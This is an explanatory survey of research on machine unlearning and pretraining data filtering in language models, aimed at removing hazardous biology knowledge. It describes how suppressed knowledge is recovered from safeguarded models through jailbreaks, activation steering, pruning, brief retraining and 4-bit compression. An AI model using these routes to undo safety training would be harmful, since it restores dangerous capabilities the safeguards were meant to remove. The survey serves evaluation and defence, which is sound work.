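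If the probe does well on statements it has not seen, the model probably still represents the answers. But the probe may be using some other difference, such as false statements tending to be shorter. Running the same procedure on a model that never learned about Velstrin would reveal this.

A probe's failure to find knowledge in a model is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that probes on models treated with RMU do not reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks still recover knowledge from those models. RMU disturbs the activations that a probe reads, but the facts can remain in the weights.

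Testers can also alter a model's activations to push it towards correct answers, but this can give a false positive. O'Brien and colleagues optimised such changes on 32 questions and applied them to their filtered models. The changes were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but did not work when the prompt left out the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes made the models better at multiple-choice tests without recovering any biology knowledge.

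### Retraining on some of the facts

If a tester retrains a model on the missing facts and it then knows them, the retraining may simply have taught them again. Deeb and Roger designed a test, retraining on T, that avoids this problem. It has four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another. Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, and *Pac-Man* came out in 1980, but knowing one date doesn't help with the other.
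2. Split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and apply the unlearning method to both.
3. Retrain the model on the facts in T.
4. Test it on the facts in V, which the retraining did not include.

Suppose the Spanish date is in T and the *Pac-Man* date is in V. Retraining on T can restore the model's tendency to answer questions about dates, but it supplies no information about *Pac-Man*. If the model can now reliably pick out the right years for V, the unlearning must have only hidden those years in its weights.

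This works because the unlearning method treated both groups alike. If the model learned a general habit from it, such as answering wrongly whenever the correct answer is a year, undoing the habit for T will probably undo it for V too.

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four datasets:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- MMLU: general exam questions, grouped so that the categories shared little information.
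- WMDP-Deduped: the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions left after they had filtered WMDP.
- Random Birthdays: invented names with random years of birth, which they taught the model by fine-tuning because it could not have known them.

In each dataset, four splits of 157 facts formed T (628 facts in total) and one formed V. The researchers unlearned the facts as ordinary prose but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the final test. They compared three unlearning methods. The first was RMU, the second trained against the unwanted facts while preserving other text, and the third trained on wrong answers. The main results include only versions that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

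They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For the three datasets of facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. The unlearning had hidden most of the information instead of removing it. Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. On the Years dataset, accuracy on V stayed high after retraining even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's retained accuracy to 25%.

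### What a recovery rate means

The recovery rate stays well above zero even after complete removal, because a model that has lost every fact still scores about 25% by guessing on questions with four options. If the original model scores 70%, complete removal gives a recovery rate of 25 / 70, or about 36%, which could be misread as a third of the knowledge coming back.

Subtracting the score from guessing gives a fairer figure:

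corrected recovery = (accuracy after retraining − 25%) / (original accuracy − 25%)

With an original score of 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of 61.6%. The corrected recovery rate is 36.6 / 45, or 81%, which still means that most of the knowledge survived.

Later studies, such as *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), often instead report the accuracy after retraining minus the accuracy before it. This favors methods that barely lowered accuracy in the first place. If retraining raises accuracy from 25% to 60% for one method and from 50% to 60% for another, the second looks better because its difference is smaller, even though both models end up equally accurate. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

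### How far to trust retraining on T

A positive result shows hidden knowledge only if T contains no information about V. To check this for Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. However, they reported the best of several training settings, and with so few questions the margin of error was about 5.5 percentage points. They could not run the same control for facts learned in pretraining, because every available model had already seen them. With WMDP-Deduped, some of the improvement on V might come from learning to exploit multiple-choice shortcuts, although retraining the original model the same way should partly correct for that.

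Small faults in the data can change the result. In an early version of Random Birthdays, a few names appeared twice with different years, and retraining recovered the birthdays after all three unlearning methods. After Deeb and Roger fixed the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the methods and stayed high only for RMU.

Those two low rates may be close to complete removal, but the model had learned those facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger suspect that such facts are stored more superficially than facts from pretraining and are easier to erase. A developer who tested unlearning on a Velstrin recipe taught by fine-tuning might therefore get an overly optimistic result.

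A negative result is only convincing if the test can find knowledge when it is there. To check that the test could do this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew birthdays were hidden. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. They also made it keep other people's birthdays, which pushed it to hide facts about particular individuals instead of birthdays in general. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%.

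The test might still miss facts that are each hidden in a different part of the network, because uncovering one would not uncover the next. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that retraining on part of the forgotten material recovered little beyond that part. Removal would produce this result, but separate hiding places could too. A rival method in the same paper had clearly left knowledge behind, because its score on the forgotten facts rose from 15% to 58% after retraining on other material.

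Retraining on T is also expensive, and it needs a set of independent facts, which rules out skills such as coding.

### How quickly should a model relearn?

An older test retrains the model on the forgotten facts themselves and measures how long it takes to relearn them, since fast relearning seems to suggest that the knowledge was still there. Deeb and Roger object that the test lacks a baseline. If a model relearns the Velstrin recipe in 50 training steps, a tester can't tell whether that is fast without knowing how long a model that never had the recipe would take to learn it.

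The right comparison for an unlearned model is a similar model trained without the material and then given the same retraining. If the unlearned model needs 50 steps of retraining and the comparison model needs 200, the difference suggests that some knowledge remained. If both need 50, the unlearned model's speed is no evidence of hidden knowledge.

Image models can quickly learn a class of picture they have never seen, so fast relearning does not prove that knowledge was hidden. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) trained image classifiers from scratch without one class, and brief retraining then raised accuracy on that class to as much as 89.4% on one dataset and 100% on another. The classifiers' general ability to recognise images made the new class easy to learn. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a model that had never seen the forgotten pictures. Every unlearned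 generator recovered less than the comparison model on handwritten digits and more on faces, so the same amount of relearning could mean different things on different data.

Slow relearning doesn't prove removal either, because a developer can train a model to relearn slowly. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) makes this an explicit goal. Deeb and Roger tested another method designed to resist fine-tuning and recovered the information after trying a wide range of training settings.

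A badly damaged model may also fail to relearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that three unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had lost their general abilities recovered at most 1.2 percentage points. Among the models that still worked, those that seemed to have forgotten most before retraining tended to recover most. One damaged version of Zephyr-7B recovered 16.5 points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26% to 55%, so retraining had restored much more than the forgotten topic. Testers should therefore report general ability before and after retraining.

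The main obstacle to a proper baseline for language models is cost, because someone has to train a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues did this on a small scale, training and releasing models of 6.9 billion parameters on equal amounts of text, with and without the relevant biology. Their computing contract for the project's pretraining came to $476,000. Researchers can now unlearn the biology in the unfiltered model, retrain it alongside a filtered one and compare how much each learns. The filtered model is a useful but imperfect baseline for relearning speed, because some relevant text may have slipped past the filter.

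## Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

The most closely tested unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. When Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, the models regained at least 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts from pretraining. Other teams have reached similar conclusions with different tests. Some newer methods seem to leave less knowledge behind, but almost all the evidence for that comes from their developers.

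### What the methods train a model to do

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a number called the loss. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the general form that most unlearning methods use:

loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set, and the retain loss, weighted by λ, falls as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to the original model.

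Gradient difference is the simplest version. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to the text y after the prompt x, and let E_F and E_R be averages over the forget set and the retain set. The loss is

L = E_F[log p(y|x)] − λ E_R[log p(y|x)]

Lowering the loss makes the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely. But the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. If the probability of the Velstrin recipe falls from one in ten to one in a million, its logarithm falls from −2.3 to −13.8, and training can still reduce the loss by pushing it lower, which can wreck the model.

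Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It compares the current probability with p₀(y|x), the probability under the original model. With r = p(y|x) / p₀(y|x), the loss is

L = −(2/β) E_F[log σ(−β log r)] − α E_R[log p(y|x)]

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), α weights the retain set and β is a positive setting. Differentiating the forget term shows that it pushes each text down just as gradient difference does, but multiplied by

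2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1. With β = 1, the multiplier drops to 0.18 once the recipe is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundredth as likely. With a smaller β, the multiplier drops more slowly.

Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Let M(t) be the activity at a chosen layer for the piece of text t, and M₀(t) the same activity in the original model. RMU picks a random direction u and a size c, and trains some of the lower layers to minimise

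L = E_F[‖M(t) − c·u‖²] + α E_R[‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²]

The forget term pulls the model's internal activity on forget-set text towards one meaningless vector, whatever the text is about. The retain term keeps the activity on other text unchanged. When a prompt touches the forgotten topic, the disturbance continues through the rest of the prompt and the model writes gibberish.

None of these losses measures what the weights still store. A model can reach a low forget loss either by losing the Velstrin recipe or by learning to recognise the topic and respond badly to it. RMU seems especially likely to teach recognition, because the lower layers have to distinguish forget-set text from everything else to scramble it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that complete, irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

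A model can score low on a test of dangerous knowledge even when its weights haven't changed. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects a model's internal activity while it runs. With this method, Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while its score on MMLU's general exam questions fell by less than one percentage point. Because the method left the weights unchanged, they still contained all the knowledge.

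### Unlearning compared with refusal training

If unlearning removes knowledge, that knowledge should be harder to recover from an unlearned model than from one that has only learned to refuse. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested this in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), using three versions of Zephyr-7B. They took the published RMU version and trained the other two themselves, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common refusal-training method.

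DPO trains a model to prefer one reply over another. Here, the preferred reply was one of 80 refusals, and the other was the correct answer to a question about hazardous biology. NPO's forget loss is DPO's loss without the preferred reply. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers limited DPO training to the same topics instead of teaching the model to refuse all kinds of harmful requests.

The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The table shows the three versions' scores, first when the tester only asks the questions and then when the tester has greater access.

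| What the tester can do | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Read the internal activity | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Change the internal activity while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Use the weights to compute a prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Delete some of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Retrain briefly on material that does not overlap with the test | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

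The scores in the first row are too close to separate the methods, so an audit that scored answers for correctness would have rated the refusal-trained model no more knowledgeable than the unlearned ones. The transcripts might look different, since RMU produces gibberish and DPO produces a polite refusal, but neither kind of output shows whether the model still has the knowledge.

The last row gives the clearest comparison. The share of the lost accuracy that came back is

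share recovered = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy before it) / (original accuracy − accuracy before it)

For RMU this is (61.6 − 29.9) / (64.4 − 29.9), or about 92%, compared with about 66% for NPO and 80% for DPO. Ordinary refusal training (DPO) therefore held up better than RMU and worse than NPO. The retraining used only a handful of biology questions from the retain set, which were too few and too different from the test questions to have taught the models the missing answers. With more questions of the same kind, all three versions recovered fully.

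RMU was also the best method at hiding the answers from someone who could only read the model's internal activity, but changing that activity restored the full original score. Changing the activity doesn't change the weights, so the knowledge must still have been in them after RMU.

The evidence is less clear for NPO. Several of its scores are no higher than the 46% that O'Brien and colleagues got by always choosing the longest answer, and even 52.7% is within the range that language models reached when they saw only the answer options. Some of what was recovered may therefore be test-taking ability. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, but it also reduced general performance more than RMU did. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1% with RMU, 52.1% with NPO and 49.7% with DPO.

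The study covered one model with 7 billion parameters, and the biology results were much clearer than those for cybersecurity, where the original model knew less. Every test that recovered knowledge needed the model's weights. Users of a hosted chat service don't have the weights, and RMU's developers had claimed protection only against such users. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether unlearning or refusal training better protects a hosted model, but it does show that no one could justifiably claim the knowledge had been removed from either the RMU or the DPO version.

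### Methods that aim to go deeper

*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* suggests that these failures may occur because unlearning changes only a few layers, which it calls cover layers. These block the answer while the knowledge stays in the other layers. Blocking the answer already makes the forget loss low, so further training would do little to change the layers underneath.

The paper's own method, KUnBR, is designed to get around the cover layers. It starts with gradient difference on the whole model, then looks for the groups of layers that the forget set would change most. It moves each group into a copy of the original model, which has no cover layers, and freezes the rest of the copy, so another round of gradient difference can change only that group. It then returns the group to the unlearned model.

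The paper used Deeb and Roger's retraining on T and their filtered set of WMDP questions.

| Method | Llama 8B, before → after retraining | Zephyr-7B, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 30.5% → 62.4% | 26.8% → 52.2% |
| NPO | 35.6% → 58.4% | 41.4% → 49.7% |
| RMU | 29.9% → 64.9% | 24.8% → 56.7% |
| KUnBR | 29.2% → 38.8% | 23.6% → 42.7% |

The original Llama and Zephyr models scored 65.6% and 59.2%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, KUnBR left about 34% of the original knowledge recoverable in Llama and 52% in Zephyr, compared with 98% and 93% for RMU. That is a real improvement if the results hold up, but a developer who used KUnBR still couldn't say the knowledge was gone.

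*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tries instead to make relearning harder. It tests this by retraining unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on 60 samples from the biology forget set. The version with NPO alone rose to 63% accuracy, about as high as the original model, while the version with the paper's added protection reached 36%. Because the retraining used forget-set material, the result does not show how much knowledge remained after unlearning.

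Outsiders have reason to be wary of such claims. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports a test of several well-known unlearning methods, some of which their developers had presented as robust. None of the methods prevented a model from relearning the biology in WMDP once the testers had tried enough learning rates, which set how large a step each round of training takes. A method can look resistant because its testers chose settings that happened not to restore the knowledge. No outside team appears to have run a similar search on KUnBR or the newer protection yet.

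### When compression undoes the unlearning

Before releasing a model, developers often round each weight to one of a small set of values so that the model needs less memory. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.30 to 0.31. Rounding moves it back to 0.30, which undoes that part of the unlearning.

How much unlearning survives compression depends on the size of the steps between the values a weight can take. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) calculates that storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 makes these steps about 16 times larger. Unlearning usually survives compression to 8 bits, but compression to 4 bits can erase it. The retain loss makes the problem worse because it discourages large changes to the weights.

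*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have forgotten when the unlearning method tried to preserve their usefulness. After 4-bit compression, they retained 83%. Compression involves no retraining and adds no new information, so the knowledge must have still been in the weights.

Later measurements show that the effect of compression depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the test on MUSE, the benchmark of news articles and books. On one of four measures of what a model remembers, SimNPO's score rose from 0 to 71.3 after compression, while the original model scored 94.0 when compressed. RMU did not get worse on any of the four. RMU therefore withstands compression even though brief retraining undoes it, so passing one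 of these tests is little evidence that a method would pass the other.

The effect also seems smaller on questions about hazardous knowledge. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, tested six existing methods and their own, MANSU, on WMDP. They calculate that ordinary unlearning changes each weight of an 8-billion-parameter model by a few millionths, hundreds of times less than the smallest rounding step. MANSU changes only the parts of the network that seem to produce the forgotten answers, and makes every change large enough to survive rounding.

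| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | Biology questions | After 4-bit compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 76.3% | – | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent (gradient difference without a retain loss) | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Compression restored only 5 of the 50 percentage points that gradient ascent had removed, and none for NPO or SimNPO. The largest rise on any WMDP subject was 13.3 points, for SimNPO on cybersecurity questions with another model, Qwen-3-8B. Sadhu and colleagues call the failure systematic, but the recovery they report for biology looks much smaller than the jump from 21% to 83%. Multiple-choice questions may be less sensitive to this failure than tests of memorised text.

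MANSU's advantage over NPO in this table is also small. On Qwen-3-8B, MANSU reduced accuracy on the biology questions only from 80.3% to 61.7%, and compression lowered that to 58.1%. Compression therefore didn't undo the unlearning, which had left most of the knowledge in place. *KUDA* (2026), which describes another new method, also reports that its unlearning withstands 8-bit and 4-bit compression. As with MANSU, the evidence comes from the developers' own tests.

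### Unlearning in agents

An agent, meaning a model that takes several steps and uses tools, can reveal a secret in places other than its final answer. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) invented people with details such as dates of birth and put these secrets in the agent's weights, its prompt or documents it could search. They checked six places for leaks, including the agent's written reasoning and the results of its tool calls.

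Yu and colleagues ran twenty published unlearning methods on secrets in the weights, the case those methods were designed for. None demonstrably removed the secrets. Some left the secret available to anyone who asked, some made the agent unusable, and others failed to match a model retrained without the secret. One method based on refusals resisted every attempt at extraction, but they could not verify that it had removed anything. Only one approach made the agent forget the right things and keep the rest. It corrupts the input and leaves the weights unchanged.

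This is the broadest outside check of unlearning methods so far, though it used invented personal data rather than hazardous knowledge. If facts added after pretraining are easier to erase, as Deeb and Roger suspect, the failures occurred on an easier version of the problem. The best-ranked method also differed between base models, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another.

Unlearning can't protect a secret stored outside the model's weights. When the secret was in the prompt or the documents, the agents leaked it on 22–86% of queries. Standard benchmarks would not have detected these leaks, because they test only for knowledge stored in the weights.

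### Removing an ability without removing knowledge

A developer might settle for a model that knows the Velstrin recipe but can't write it out. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (April 2026) suggest in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* that something like this is possible. They looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for harmless tasks, and set them to zero. These made up only 0.0005–0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

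The change sharply reduced harmful answers under several strong jailbreaks in three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers also removed the models' ability to refuse, the models often wrote incoherent text instead of a usable answer. Weights found using examples of one kind of harm, such as malicious software, also mattered for unrelated kinds, such as hate speech.

The models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain why they were dangerous. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored their ability to write harmful answers, although some of these answers had the right form but no useful content. Orgad and colleagues conclude that they had disrupted the models' ability to produce harmful text but left much of the underlying knowledge in place. When they tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's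 other abilities.

The results could be useful to a company that wants a model to moderate content, since a moderator has to understand harmful text but doesn't need to write it. They also complicate auditing. If a tester removes a model's refusals and then gets only nonsense about Velstrin, they might conclude that the model no longer knows the recipe, when it has only lost the ability to write it down. Multiple-choice questions or retraining might still reveal the knowledge.

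Pruning made the models worse at following instructions and more likely to refuse harmless requests, including some for financial advice. Orgad and colleagues present the work as a way to study models and do not claim that it is ready to protect a deployed one.

### What else the model forgets

Unlearning also damages knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and the usual tests often miss this damage. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose most of its knowledge of microbiology while its overall score barely drops. The 100 safe biology questions from Diamant and colleagues, who had no part in developing RMU or NPO, reveal more of the damage, as the results for Zephyr-7B show.

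| Method | WMDP biology, asked directly | WMDP biology, with stronger elicitation | MMLU | Safe questions on nearby topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 52.8% | 28% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 41.4% | 47.4% | 67% |

RMU lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point and its accuracy on the nearby topics by more than half. SimNPO preserved the most nearby knowledge, but the testers' direct questions showed that it had also removed the least of the hazardous knowledge. A language model wrote the safe questions. A human expert checked the cybersecurity set, but nobody with the right expertise checked the biology set. The original model answered 98% of the safe questions correctly, so a few faulty ones would not explain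 losses this large.

Part of the damage comes from aiming for too low a score. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions, in which the researchers judged 20 to be harmless, such as which command changes a file's permissions. If a model that originally scored 58% kept that accuracy on the harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

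(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 30%

A developer who keeps training until the score reaches 25% is therefore probably removing or hiding some harmless knowledge too. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), which studied requests to stop models from reproducing songs and books, found that the choice of forget set also affected how well the unlearning worked and what else it damaged.

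Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for damage from unlearning in models' written answers. They wrote harmless questions using keywords from the forget set, and a judge model rated the answers from 1 to 10. None of the original models' answers got the lowest rating, which mostly means gibberish or a fragment. After unlearning, the share of such answers was 45.7% with RMU, 31.7% with a form of NPO and 75.2% with GAKL, a form of gradient ascent. The RMU model's MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points and the GAKL model's by 1.9. The RMU model could no longer coherently answer a question about how virology relates to medicine and other sciences.

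They also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that would make the unlearned models fail, including questions on more distant topics. With RMU, 98.7% of the 75 questions in the final set got the lowest rating. The search kept questions because they had produced bad answers, so the result shows that a search can find such failures, but not how often an ordinary user would encounter them.

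Ko and colleagues found the holes difficult to fill. They took a model that had stopped giving harmful answers after unlearning and retrained it on the harmless questions it now failed. One form of retraining repaired all the answers about nearby topics, but the model again gave harmful answers to 90% of the prompts in the forget set. Another form reduced that figure to 10% but left more holes open. When they instead added the failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, the harmful answers did not return, but new holes appeared. After the second of three such rounds, 65.2% of the answers about nearby topics got the lowest rating, up from 38.5% before the repairs.

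## Can a model be kept from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place?

Developers can use data filtering to leave dangerous material out of the training text, so the model learns less of it. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge after training has spread it through the model's weights. In experiments on small models, knowledge was harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning. But someone with the weights and suitable text could still train the filtered model on what had been left out.

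Filtering also comes closer to the strict definition of removal than any method that works on a trained model. If no training document gives the WHO's founding year and the rest of the data gives no clue to it, the weights can't depend on the year, and no inspector could read it from them. Both conditions are hard to meet, because filters miss some documents and models can infer some facts from others.

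### How to filter 410 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* is still the most thorough public test of the idea on hazardous topics. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data, aiming for a model that knew little of the biology in WMDP but was otherwise normal.

The researchers first built a list of keywords. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers on the unwanted topics and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. It then checked each term for relevance to biological risk, leaving 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training text, so about 92% of the documents were kept using almost no computation.

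The remaining documents could then go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The researchers removed a document if any part of it scored above about 1%. Even applying both steps to all the text added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The main phase used 500 billion tokens from web pages, and the final phase used 50 billion tokens with more science and more examples of following instructions. The "strong" filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase (about 35 million) and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak" filter differed only in the final phase,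 where the classifier screened the flagged documents and removed 4.96% of all documents in that phase.

Both filters discarded a lot of harmless text. In a labelled test set, the keyword list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant. Even with the classifier, the weak filter removed a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting software from copying.

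### What the filtered models still knew

| Training text | WMDP biology, without the easiest shortcut questions | WMDP biology, answer options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General performance barely changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

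On the biology questions, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden. When the options were visible, it kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance (9.7 of 18.2 percentage points). Shortcuts still present in the multiple-choice questions may explain some of that lead. General biology knowledge, which the filter was supposed to leave in place, may also help the model rule out wrong options.

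The unfiltered model had little biology knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger but was trained on far more text, scored 64.6% on the questions in the first biology column. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a weak model's score near chance, but a stronger model might learn more from whatever the filter missed.

### How well the ignorance lasts

To test whether the missing knowledge was easy to restore, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on papers from WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

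One of these comparisons was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on unwanted topics. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles, with no special biology content, quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. This fits the idea that circuit breaking only hid the knowledge, whereas the filtered models never had it.

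Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the text used in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to retrain a model for 100 steps could continue for thousands more at little extra cost. They expect collecting good text to be harder, since it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that somebody who already had the text could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That claim goes further than the original paper, in which O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resisting this amount of retraining.

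O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information. They had a language model rewrite the unwanted papers with wrong facts and mixed the results into the final phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on one test, but it often raised the filtered models' biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

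### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document may contain one dangerous paragraph, and removing the whole document also discards the harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to remove it while preserving biology, a closely related field.

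The main difficulty was labelling, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The researchers used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe, and picked out 600 related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring tokens then needed less evidence to count as medical, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Running the tool on the whole training text would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a small classifier that needed less.

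Rathi and Radford used the classifier's labels in two ways. In one, the model could still read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the tokens, so the model never saw them. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared both methods with filtering whole documents.

For the largest model, replacing medical tokens caused a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for filtering documents. The slowdown is

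compute slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

Suppose a developer spends $7 million on computing to train a filtered model. If filtering causes a 7,000-fold slowdown, the model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained for $1,000. Even a $1,000 model knows a little medicine, and any finite slowdown likewise leaves the filtered model with some knowledge.

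The 7,000-fold slowdown can be converted into a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The slowdown therefore makes a model with 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model about 84 times smaller (√7,000), with some 21 million parameters. With document filtering, the equivalent is about 330 million. The smallest model in the study had more than 21 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending a trend line past the models they trained. The large advantage over document filtering is more certain than the exact 7,000 figure.

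Other tests also favoured token filtering. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and lost little elsewhere, apart from a slight drop in biology. On commonly searched health questions, a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's.

An attacker can retrain the filtered model instead of starting again, so the slowdown doesn't measure how hard the filter is to undo. The researchers measured that separately, by counting how much medical text each of the largest models needed to catch up with the unfiltered one. Compared with a model unlearned with RMU, the model with replaced tokens needed about 13 times as much text, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

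### Training against a topic from the start

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with unlearning throughout pretraining. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step of gradient ascent, which made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent can wreck a finished model, but here ordinary training continued between the steps and repaired most of the damage.

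They then retrained each model on medical articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took for the largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters.

| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens |
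| DETER | 2.09 million tokens |

Undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, and DETER's advantage grew with model size. But undoing document filtering took only 0.10 million tokens, about the length of one book, so undoing DETER took about twenty books. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every method they tested could be undone with a small amount of training.

These amounts are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because the tests differ. A model gets better at predicting medical articles as soon as it picks up their vocabulary and style, which takes much less text than learning to answer questions correctly. When retraining ended, the DETER model still scored lower on medical questions than the document-filtered model, but no longer scored lower than the token-filtered one.

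DETER also weakens the argument that the knowledge cannot be in the weights. A filtered model is never trained on the Velstrin recipe, but DETER uses the recipe to adjust the weights. Training that makes the right text less likely can leave information about that text in the weights. In the WHO example, a model that always picked the wrong year still contained the right one. Glarou and Jaggi leave open how much medical knowledge remains in their models and whether the amount differs between methods.

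### The same test on protein models

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data.

Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The effect grew with model size. In the largest models, the correlation between predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations on viral proteins fell by 0.124. Smaller models showed no clear loss on that task, because they were poor at it even without filtering.

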